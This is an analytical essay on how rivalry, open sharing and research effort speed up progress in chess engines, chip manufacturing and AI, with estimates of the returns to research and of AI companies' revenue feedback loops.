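Stockfish's developers could train their network on Leela's games because Leela's team, their main rival, had published the data. AI companies mostly keep their data and methods to themselves. Competition gives people a reason to improve a program, and coordination lets them build on each other's work instead of repeating it. A public contest can provide both competition and coordination, because the competitors agree on a problem and a way to measure success before they compete.

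### Tournaments, prizes and rating lists

The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, began holding computer chess tournaments in 1970. Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, attributes the steady progress of chess programs to the game's clear standard. A new technique was worth having if it helped a program win, and anyone could easily check whether it did. He thinks the tournaments also gave programmers a sense of camaraderie.

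Bets and prizes brought publicity. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when the program Chess 4.7 scored only 1.5 points against him, according to Regan's list of matches. In 1989 Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0. Deep Blue's designers later won the $100,000 Fredkin Prize for beating the world champion. The money can't have been IBM's main reason for building Deep Blue, since paying a team of engineers to work on custom chips for years costs far more.

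Deep Thought came out of a rivalry at Carnegie Mellon. Hans Berliner's machine HiTech became the first with a recognized rating above 2,400, in 1988. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues, working separately, built Deep Thought, the first machine with a grandmaster's rating. Berliner's team thought that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future, while Hsu's predicted that searching 14 or 15 levels deep would produce a rating of 3,400. Deep Blue fell between the two predictions, but it was strong enough to beat Kasparov. A single coordinated project might have followed Berliner, the senior researcher, and abandoned the approach that worked.

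Most of the strongest chess programs for home computers were commercial products. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played thousands of games on standard hardware and published the ratings, which gave buyers an independent comparison. The top rating on its list rose by 1,942 points between 1984 and 2020, an average of 54 a year, including the gains from faster computers.

The Swedish list is uncertain evidence that progress stops when one program has no serious challenger. Versions of Rybka led it at the end of every year from 2008 to 2012, all on the same hardware, and the top rating fell from 3,238 to 3,221. Over the next four years, Komodo and Stockfish alternated in first place, and the top rating rose by 145 points, still on the same hardware. But Houdini, which beat Stockfish 25–23 in a major final in 2013, never appears among the year-end leaders, so Rybka's long lead may only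 reflect which programs the association tested.

### Did losing to Leela make Stockfish better?

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a long match between its two best engines. Leela, which uses a neural network, beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in a 2019 final and 52.5–47.5 in a 2020 final. Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network, NNUE, in August 2020, and these losses may have pushed them to do so.

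The timing doesn't fit this story well. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, still used hand-written rules but was already 50 points stronger than the version before it. In July 2020 the blog Chess for All Ages (2020) noted that Stockfish 11 had recently beaten Leela in TCEC. When the next season opened on August 6, a key question was whether Stockfish would appear with NNUE, according to *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*. Stockfish's developers had therefore already regained the title when they adopted NNUE, and they took the network from shogi, not from Leela.

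Leela could still have influenced the developers if it had narrowly lost both finals. AlphaZero and Leela had shown that a neural network could judge chess positions better than hand-written rules, and that would have been just as good a reason to try one. The defeats may also have attracted volunteers or made the developers more willing to accept a radical change, but we can't tell from the match results.

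Stockfish has since won every TCEC final, 12 in a row by 2026, and every main championship on Chess.com since late 2020. If it had needed a close rival to keep improving, its progress should have slowed sharply. Stockfish's developers reported that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero, which had come out a little over three years earlier, a gain of just under 50 points a year. Between April 2022 and September 2026, versions 16 to 19 together added at most 186 points, or about 42 a year.

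This comparison is rough, since all the figures come from matches between versions of Stockfish and the later ones are the best results from several tests. They still show that progress continued without a close rival, though a stronger challenger might have made Stockfish improve faster. Leela also came fairly close in 2023, losing one final 52–48. And a programmer who wants to change Stockfish must show that the new version beats the current one, so contributors always have an opponent of nearly equal strength.

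### Open code and a shared queue of tests

Coordination in computer chess depends on a shared protocol. Since 2000, programmers have been able to use the Universal Chess Interface, in which an engine receives the position and the time left, and sends back its move, as lines of text. Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, one of the two people who wrote it, was selling his own engine, Shredder. Engines that use the protocol can play thousands of games without anyone entering the moves.

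The protocol also makes it easy for volunteers to run rating lists. The Swedish list ended in 2023, but a group called CCRL was still publishing its own in September 2026. Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* that the group's testers adjust the time limits to match the speed of a particular Intel processor, which makes games from different computers comparable.

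Marco Costalba started Stockfish in 2008 by copying Glaurung, Tord Romstad's open-source chess engine. The two exchanged improvements until Stockfish was clearly stronger and Romstad dropped Glaurung. When Fishtest, Stockfish's distributed testing system, opened in 2013, Costalba described it as the last of three steps. Romstad had published the code of finished versions, Stockfish's developers had then published each change as they made it, and now anyone could see and contribute to the tests. In the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, Costalba wrote that most engine authors were still "very secretive and jealous of their work".

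Houdini's developer replied that testing was the easy part, since anyone could buy two cheap servers and play 100,000 games a day, but somebody still had to think of improvements. Others in the thread thought programmers would get new ideas from a public record of what had worked and what had failed. Gary Linscott, who created Fishtest, added that it would spare programmers the work of running games on many computers.

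Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the 12 months after Fishtest opened and reached the top of the major rating lists. It lost two TCEC finals in 2013, to Houdini and Komodo, but won the next one, in May 2014. The 120-point gain was more than twice what Stockfish typically added per year later on, although the easier improvements were probably still available in 2013.

More computing power can't fully explain why the open project overtook its commercial rivals. Soon after it opened, Fishtest had played 400,000 games on up to six computers. Houdini's author could have played as many in four days on his two servers. But many more volunteers joined Fishtest during the year, so some of the gain probably came from their computers and some from new contributors' ideas, though we can't tell from the record how much came from each.

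### How rival chip makers planned together

Stockfish's contributors share almost everything. Chip makers kept their designs and manufacturing methods secret but still found a way to coordinate.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. To sustain this, manufacturers needed many technologies to improve together. They print a chip's pattern by shining ultraviolet light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. A better laser helps little if the coating can't record a finer pattern, and the two may come from different companies.

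In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association brought chip makers, suppliers and researchers together to write a roadmap. European and Asian companies joined later in the decade. The roadmap listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, year by year, over about 15 years, and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Companies could then work on the listed problems in secret, knowing when the rest of the industry would need solutions.

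The roadmap also gave companies a target to beat. The 1994 edition forecast chips with 0.18-micrometer features for 2001, but the 1997 edition moved that date up to 1999.

Gordon Moore had described the trend in 1965, long before the roadmap, so chips could improve exponentially without one. Burfoot attributes the earlier progress to commercial rivalry and a shared expectation that another doubling was possible. Many companies failed, but faster chips improved almost every use of a computer, so research was profitable for those that succeeded. Burfoot quotes the engineer Carver Mead, who said of Moore's law that "it's about human belief". A supplier that expects chips to improve on schedule has a reason to get its own equipment ready in time, even if no one coordinates the work.

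Published scaling laws may have had a similar effect in machine learning. They gave every company roughly the same forecast of how much a larger training run would help, which made it less risky to order chips and build data centers years ahead.

### Benchmarks with public data and code

The nearest equivalent of a chess tournament in machine learning is a benchmark with a public leaderboard. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that three practices, which have to occur together, explain the field's speed better than any single invention: researchers share their data, share code that anyone can rerun exactly, and compete for the best score on a task with fixed rules.

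Researchers need an experiment's data to repeat it, a method's code to build on it, and a common task to agree on what counts as an improvement. In some contests funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, entrants could keep their methods confidential, so others learned who had won but not necessarily how.

With all three practices in place, a researcher can rerun someone else's experiment within minutes, change one thing and submit the result. Competitors then copy the code and try to beat the new score. Donoho thinks this lets many more people contribute and saves them from doubting every result they didn't produce themselves. In psychology, by contrast, researchers in a large study cited by *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) found 38% of the code unusable and could reproduce only 31% of the analyses.

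The NanoGPT speedrun works the way Donoho describes, and METR's history of its records shows how much sharing can matter. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the improvement came from techniques that contributors took directly from papers and software libraries.

Donoho makes a much bolder claim about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He thinks researchers would have made similar progress using other methods, given the same practices and investment. Nobody can rerun the field's history to test this, but the results for language models count against it, because Transformers improved faster with more compute than LSTMs did. The choice of method therefore mattered a great deal once computers became large enough. Donoho himself estimates that the world's total computing power has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones appeared, which makes it hard to credit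 the speed of progress mainly to sharing.

Protein folding is also hard to square with Donoho's argument. Researchers in that field have held a public contest since 1994, and Donoho says they have followed all three practices rigorously. Their results improved gradually for decades. The big jump came when DeepMind entered with a new method and, in Donoho's words, "overwhelming computational resources".

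Shared benchmarks can also fail to produce much progress. Burfoot's example is automated planning, where researchers agreed on test problems such as delivering packages with the least time and fuel. The general problem turned out to be too hard, and he suspected that apparent improvements came from exploiting quirks of the tests.

In 2011, Burfoot thought AI was progressing slowly because its researchers had no common standard like winning at chess. As a standard, he proposed a competition to compress large collections of text. This is nearly the same task as predicting the next word, because a program that knows which words are likely can give them shorter codes. He predicted that the resulting models would be dramatically better at translation and grammatical analysis than systems built for those tasks. Large language models have since fulfilled much of this prediction. Predicting text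 gave researchers a single number to improve, as chess had, and the improvements carried over to many other tasks.

### What AI companies stopped publishing

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI based its GPT models on it. In March 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or training data, citing competition as well as safety.

Secrecy is more profitable in AI than in some other industries. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from its patent, but the AI researcher Nur Ahmed says in a Chinese news report, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), that AI companies often gain very little from disclosure. Another researcher points out in the same report that Google patented parts of the Transformer, yet nobody pays Google for using it.

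John Ioannidis of Stanford University looked for scientific papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading role in a paper. OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study somewhat understates how much these companies publish, because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now describe much of their work.

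Concerns about trade secrets also led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, according to an October 2026 Reuters report described in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

### How far behind are the followers?

If secrecy worked well, the leading companies should be pulling away from everyone else. One way to check is to look at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

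Raschka's figures show no clear trend since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier analysis. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the lag at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions. The difference suggests that some developers of open models train heavily for the public tests. All these estimates may also be too low because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

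Open weights don't reveal everything about how a developer made a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Followers are keeping up even though neither the leaders nor the other followers publish full instructions for making their models.

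A three-month lag is also short given how fast compute and algorithmic efficiency grow. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, their product grows by a factor of about 2.2 in three months (24^0.25). A developer with half the leader's compute would therefore be almost three months behind even if it knew all of the leader's methods.

However, a follower can keep up without learning those methods. It can train on the leader's output, as in distillation, or rediscover the same improvements after seeing that a better model is possible. The lag therefore doesn't directly measure how fast ideas spread, but it does show that secrecy has not yet given the leading companies a long head start. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could still pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which followers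 can't copy from a paper or a set of weights.

Chess developers can adopt each other's methods even faster. In 2020 Igel, a much weaker engine than Stockfish, added NNUE within months of the first working version for Stockfish, and then won its division of TCEC.

### Does rivalry between AI companies help?

*Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, found that British companies patented most in industries with a medium level of competition, and less where it was very weak or very strong. The economists counted the patents of 311 companies from 1973 to 1994, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They treated low profit margins in an industry as a sign of strong competition.

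Their explanation depends on how far apart the companies are. When two companies are level, fierce competition keeps both their profits low, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A company far behind has less reason to innovate, because catching up would only earn it those same low profits. When competition is weak, companies tend to stay level, and a little more of it makes them innovate. When it is very strong, one company soon pulls ahead, and many industries end up with a leader and a follower with little reason to innovate.

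The pattern may not hold everywhere. In *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013), Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with US manufacturers and found that more competition went with slightly less innovation. Competition can also make research faster but worse. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who determine the structures of proteins. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and researchers finished those projects sooner but did lower-quality work.

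Leading AI companies resemble the evenly matched companies in Aghion's explanation. Interconnects counts about four substantial providers of closed models, and a company that stopped improving could lose its lead within months, so each has a reason to spend heavily. But many more developers offer open models, which hold down prices and could discourage companies that are further behind. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI.

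People who think rivalry speeds up AI point to the pressure it puts on companies to spend. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Earlier releases don't necessarily mean faster research, since a company may have already trained the model. Still, customers and investors can see who is ahead, and a company that falls behind will find it harder to pay for its next model.

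Others emphasize the waste from duplicated experiments. Most of the compute that AI companies spend on research and development goes into experiments, and when a company keeps its failures secret, its rivals spend money repeating them. Stockfish's contributors avoid much of this duplication because Fishtest's record of tests is public. Suppose rivalry makes every AI company double its spending, but secrecy means that half of all experiments repeat work done elsewhere. The industry then runs no more distinct experiments than it would have with the original spending and full sharing.

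The chip industry offers some evidence that sharing reduces this kind of duplication. In 1987 a group of US chip makers formed a research consortium called Sematech, with government support. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996) estimated that its members spent about $300 million a year less on research and development than they would have otherwise, as would be expected if they had stopped duplicating each other's research. But the consortium could have saved its members money without making chips improve any faster.

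Repeated work isn't always wasted, as the two teams at Carnegie Mellon showed, and open sharing can lead everyone to try the same thing. For a 2015 paper on "open" disclosure of innovations, Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran a programming contest in computational biology. Some entrants could see each other's solutions during the contest, and others only afterward. Early sharing helped people improve the approaches that already worked, but they experimented less and explored fewer alternatives.

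Companies could also coordinate to go more slowly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China let each other see all their AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that under this plan any researcher could look at anyone else's training code and results and run the same experiments. That would remove most of the duplication between companies and might speed up research a great deal. But the plan is meant to let the two governments see which research is dangerous and agree to ban it.

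## How much progress does more research effort buy?

Repeating a rival's experiments wastes effort, but even in a field where nobody repeated anything, each extra researcher might add less than the last. The easiest improvements go first, and people get in each other's way. Economists describe these effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in productivity. Applied to software, it is

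growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra work is wasted. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

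Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, written r. When research effort rises by one percent, efficiency eventually rises by r percent.

For Stockfish, λ is estimated at 0.392 and β at 0.476, which makes r about 0.825. If the developers permanently double their effort, efficiency at first grows 31% faster, because 2^0.392 is 1.31. Further improvements get harder as efficiency rises above where it would otherwise have been. Once it is about 1.8 times as high (2^0.825), the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and growth returns to its old rate. Doubling the effort therefore produces a single 1.8-fold gain. For efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, effort has to keep growing too.

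### Measuring the returns for Stockfish

The values for Stockfish come from *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024). To measure the engine's efficiency, they converted the Elo gains that Stockfish's developers had measured since 2013 into compute savings, counting every 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. To measure research effort, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, averaged over a month.

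They then estimated λ and β by fitting a version of the model that allows for sudden jumps, like the one NNUE caused in 2020, to 255 measurements of efficiency. The best fit gave r = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, which implies a 95% range of roughly 0.53 to 1.12.

A simpler method gives a much higher estimate of r. If effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily for a long time, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, so this method gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

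The simple method gives the wrong answer when efficiency isn't yet growing at the rate that growth in effort can sustain. If volunteers had run the same number of tests every year, Stockfish would still have improved, because thousands of tests a year would yield some improvements. But effort would have grown by 0%, and dividing by zero growth would make the estimated returns infinite. The method credits growth in effort with progress that the original level of effort would have produced anyway.

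Erdil and colleagues also tested whether their measure of effort mattered. Their model fit the data better when it included effort, and if effort didn't matter, an improvement this large would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand. They then fitted the model with and without effort to the first 80% of the data and used each version to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version that included effort, which they considered weaker evidence than they would have liked.

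### Other software, and the US economy

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of improvement. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
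| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers handle problems like 3-SAT. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits; for example, it can find the cheapest way to supply several shops from several warehouses. In reinforcement learning, a program is more efficient if it needs less practice to learn a task.

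A field can progress quickly without high returns to research effort. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solvers, but its estimated returns are less than half as high. The figures imply that the number of computer vision authors almost doubled every year, while the number of SAT solving authors grew by less than 10% a year.

The ranges are wide because one growth rate can't separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues had to start from a broad guess about both and see how far the single observation narrowed it. The SAT figure is especially shaky because they derived it by combining one paper's finding, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

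Returns to research effort look much lower for the US economy as a whole. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, and fitting the model gives an r of about 0.25. At that value, doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by only 19%.

The evidence that research effort caused even this much progress is weak. Productivity and effort both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, which makes 67 years of data about as informative as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that their measure of effort had no effect on productivity. Few people doubt that research raises productivity, but that belief has to rest on other evidence.

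### Chips and the problem of counting researchers

The data on the US economy come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. The paper also estimates that keeping up Moore's law in semiconductors took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Measured by r, returns to research on chips are among the best on record, although people often cite them as poor. Over about 42 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore brought roughly five doublings of density, an r of about 5, even though improving chips got much harder.

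The result depends on whom Bloom and colleagues counted as working on chips. They generally measured effort as research spending divided by a typical researcher's wage. Chip research draws on chemistry, optics and software, and some of the people who contributed worked in other industries. If the relevant effort had doubled eight times instead of four, r would be about 2.6.

In 2021 Alexey Guzey and colleagues criticized the paper on these grounds. According to Erdil and colleagues, Guzey's group argued that reasonable adjustments to the measure of effort would change the findings, especially those on Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues thought their own results for the US economy strengthened the criticism, because a good measure of effort should have predicted progress better.

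Bloom and colleagues dropped several cases because of this problem. They wanted to include the price of light, which has fallen enormously, but didn't know how to count everyone who had worked on the generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to the fall.

### How far to trust the chess figure

Stockfish has much better records than the chip industry, but its number of tests is also an imperfect measure of effort. The count leaves out the shogi programmers' work on NNUE and the computing that produced Leela's games, and it includes short and long tests equally.

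The pace of progress could also affect how much effort developers put in. When NNUE arrived, they had many new things to try. If developers run more tests whenever progress looks likely, effort will rise along with progress even if the extra tests achieve little, and the estimate of r will be too high. If they run more tests when improvements are hard to find, the estimate will be too low.

Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes effort and affects progress only through effort. For example, a company might donate its spare computers for a few months for reasons unrelated to chess. Erdil and colleagues looked for something like this but found nothing with enough data.

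The conversion from Elo to compute may matter even more. In this model, r is inversely proportional to the number of Elo points gained per doubling of compute. If a doubling added 50 points instead of 99, the same rating gains would represent about twice as many doublings of efficiency, and r would be about 1.6.

How much a chess engine's rating changes with compute depends on how strong the engine already is. When Hippke repeatedly halved Stockfish 8's compute, the first halving lowered its rating by 14 points, and some later ones lowered it by more than 200. A fixed conversion from rating points to compute therefore undervalues improvements to an engine that is already very strong.

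This could make it look as if ideas are getting harder to find. Stockfish gained 120 points in the year after Fishtest opened, but only about 42 a year between 2022 and 2026. If each doubling of efficiency was always worth 99 points, efficiency grew 2.3-fold in that first year and only 1.3-fold a year in the later period. But if a doubling was worth only 35 points by the 2020s, efficiency grew 2.3-fold a year in the later period too. In that case, progress would not have slowed, and r would be well above 1.

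A direct comparison of two versions suggests that the fixed conversion overstates the gain instead. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. The developers' own tests put the versions 631 points apart, which the fixed conversion turns into an 82-fold gain. Matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate rating differences, and this seems to have more than offset the shrinking rating gain from each doubling of compute. Scaling the estimate to match the 32-fold gain would lower r to about 0.65.

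The standard error of 0.15 measures only how much r might vary by chance if the number of tests is the right measure of effort, the conversion is correct, and effort causes progress instead of following it. A reasonable range for r in chess is much wider and extends well above 1.

### Estimates for language models

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models in two ways. The first measures effort by the number of papers on language processing that used deep learning, and gives a central estimate of 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21.

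Counting papers leaves out a lot. Language models use residual connections, for example, which let information skip over some of a network's layers, and much of the inspiration for these came from computer vision. Papers also say little about how much computing went into experiments. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, which combines OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025:

r = g_A / (s · g_K + (1 − s) · g_L)

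Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, compute and staff, and s is compute's share of research spending. In a competitive market, this share should show how much compute contributes to research. Ho and Whitfill put it at about 0.67. Efficiency was growing threefold a year, compute about 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. The formula uses continuous growth rates, which are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85, and gives an r of about 0.96, half the estimate from papers.

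Two papers from 2026 reached similar figures. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that both efficiency and effort had roughly tripled each year, so r was about 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) focused mainly on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Tadepalli combined the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions with three estimates of training efficiency, then divided the result by the growth in staff.

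| Estimate | Measure of effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, from papers | Papers on language processing and deep learning | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI | Staff and compute | 0.96 | not given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute | about 1 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli also lists two earlier estimates for AI software, both from Forethought in 2025. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* has a range of 1 to 4, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has a central value of 1.2, which comes from computer vision.

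All these figures depend on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates range from 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year. If OpenAI's staff and compute grew as Ho and Whitfill assumed, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would imply an r of about 1.6, and a tenfold gain would imply an r of 2.

Some of the measured gain may not come from research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that algorithmic progress may owe more to the steady growth of compute than to new discoveries. The yearly gain was 2.1-fold at the compute levels of the time but only 1.3-fold at a fixed small scale, which is about a third as much on a logarithmic scale. If the same ratio held for the gains behind Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89, the returns to research alone would be about 0.67.

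Other errors would make the estimates too low. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. Companies also use ideas from universities, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly, so counting academic work would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r.

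### More researchers or more compute?

Doubling research effort can mean hiring twice as many people, buying twice as much compute for experiments, or both. Ho and Whitfill's second estimate assumes both. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the contribution and people for one-third, the returns to hiring alone are a third as large. By their two estimates, doubling the staff alone would eventually raise efficiency by about 25% or 55%, compared with 95% or 270% for doubling both.

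Nobody knows whether two-thirds is the right share for compute. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) found that over five decades, a 1% rise in computing resources was associated with only a 0.2% rise in AI research output. That study measured research output differently and covered many years when experiments were small. If compute's share were 0.2 at OpenAI too, the second estimate would rise from 0.96 to about 1.2, because staff has grown more slowly than compute.

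Researchers and compute may also be poor substitutes for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite results depending on how they treated the size of experiments. Extra researchers can make up for scarce compute if small experiments remain useful as the leading models grow, but they achieve little without more compute if experiments have to grow too. Chess programmers had less trouble with this because a test game takes about a minute however strong the engine is.

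### Does AI research have higher returns than chess research?

Three of the four estimates for language models are around 1, well within the range for chess. The fourth, Ho and Whitfill's 1.89, is well above the chess estimate of 0.825, and the two ranges barely overlap.

Even the apparent difference may come from the method. Researchers had hundreds of measurements for Stockfish and could see how progress responded as effort changed, but they had only an average growth rate for language models. In the four other fields where Erdil and colleagues had so little data, fitting the model gave estimates 1% to 29% lower than simple division did. For Stockfish, simple division gives 2.4, which is higher than any central estimate for language models, and fitting the model lowers that by about two-thirds. A detailed record of progress in language models might lower their figure by as much.

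There is no good evidence that research effort brings higher returns in general AI than it did in chess. The clearer difference is how fast effort has grown. Fishtest's volunteers completed about 23% more tests each year, while OpenAI's combined staff and compute grew about 3.2-fold a year by Ho and Whitfill's figures. If r were 0.825 in both cases, effort growing at Stockfish's pace would eventually raise efficiency by about 20% a year, and effort growing at OpenAI's pace would raise it 2.6-fold a year. As long as companies can keep expanding their staff and compute at this rate, AI research can therefore advance much faster than chess research even if extra effort is no more productive.

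## Does being useful for many tasks give general AI an extra driver?

Being useful for many tasks may give general AI two drivers of progress that chess engines lacked. The first is reinvestment. AI companies can keep adding staff and compute only if somebody pays for them. A general AI system can earn money in many kinds of work, whereas a chess engine earns it only from people who want to play or study chess, and the AI system's developer can spend that money on a better system. The second is transfer, in which a single improvement to a model makes it better at many tasks at once.

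### Budgets in chess and AI

Chess programming never had much funding, and success brought in little more. The cost of the computers used for top-level chess fell after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, even though engines kept getting stronger. A player who already loses every game to an engine has little reason to pay for one that is 50 rating points stronger. The strongest engine today is free, and volunteers test it.

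Volunteers have given Fishtest 20,900 years of processor time, which would cost about $3.7 million at two cents an hour, a plausible rent for one processor core. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, the company spends more in two hours than all of Fishtest's processor time would cost, although some of the money pays for running models for customers.

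AI companies' revenue has grown as their models have improved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

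OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. Growth then slowed in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). The research firm Sacra put Anthropic's at $80 billion in October.

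Spending on chips is much larger than this revenue. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October, up 110% from a year earlier. At their August pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have needed about a year to earn that much, so their customers can't have paid for most of those chips. Much of the money must have come from other technology companies and from investors.

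The buyers also got less extra computing than these sums suggest. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia's net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion on total revenue of $115.8 billion, so more than half of what customers paid was profit. Nvidia can spend some of that profit on designing better chips, but it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter.

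### How revenue turns into better models

Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which funds compute and data for still better models. The strength of the loop depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. For example, a 1% improvement in capabilities might eventually lead, through extra revenue and compute, to a further 0.5% improvement, then another 0.25%, and so on. The total would be 2%, double the original gain. If each round produced a larger improvement than the last, progress would keep speeding up without outside help.

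Leaving aside AI that does research itself, their formula for the strength of the loop comes to

strength = y × (t + d + a × r_c)

Here, revenue rises by y% after a 1% rise in capabilities. Capabilities rise by t% with 1% more training compute, by d% with 1% more data and by a% with 1% higher algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by r_c% after a 1% rise in research compute. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the strength is above 1.

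Cunningham and colleagues leave this estimate to future work, but a rough one is possible. If capabilities are defined as algorithmic efficiency times training compute, t and a both equal 1. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply an r_c of about 0.64, and this estimate leaves out d for simplicity. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps three- to sixfold, so capabilities on this measure have grown 12- to 24-fold a year. Revenue has grown about 3.5-fold a year, which puts y between 0.4 and 0.5 and the strength between about 0.65 and 0.83.

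On these figures, the loop greatly amplifies progress but can't sustain an acceleration alone. The estimate attributes all revenue growth to better models, though some of it came from people learning to use the models they already had, so the loop's true strength may be lower. But revenue also pays for researchers, and counting them raises the range to between 0.77 and 0.99. That is too close to 1 for such rough arithmetic to settle whether the loop could sustain an acceleration alone.

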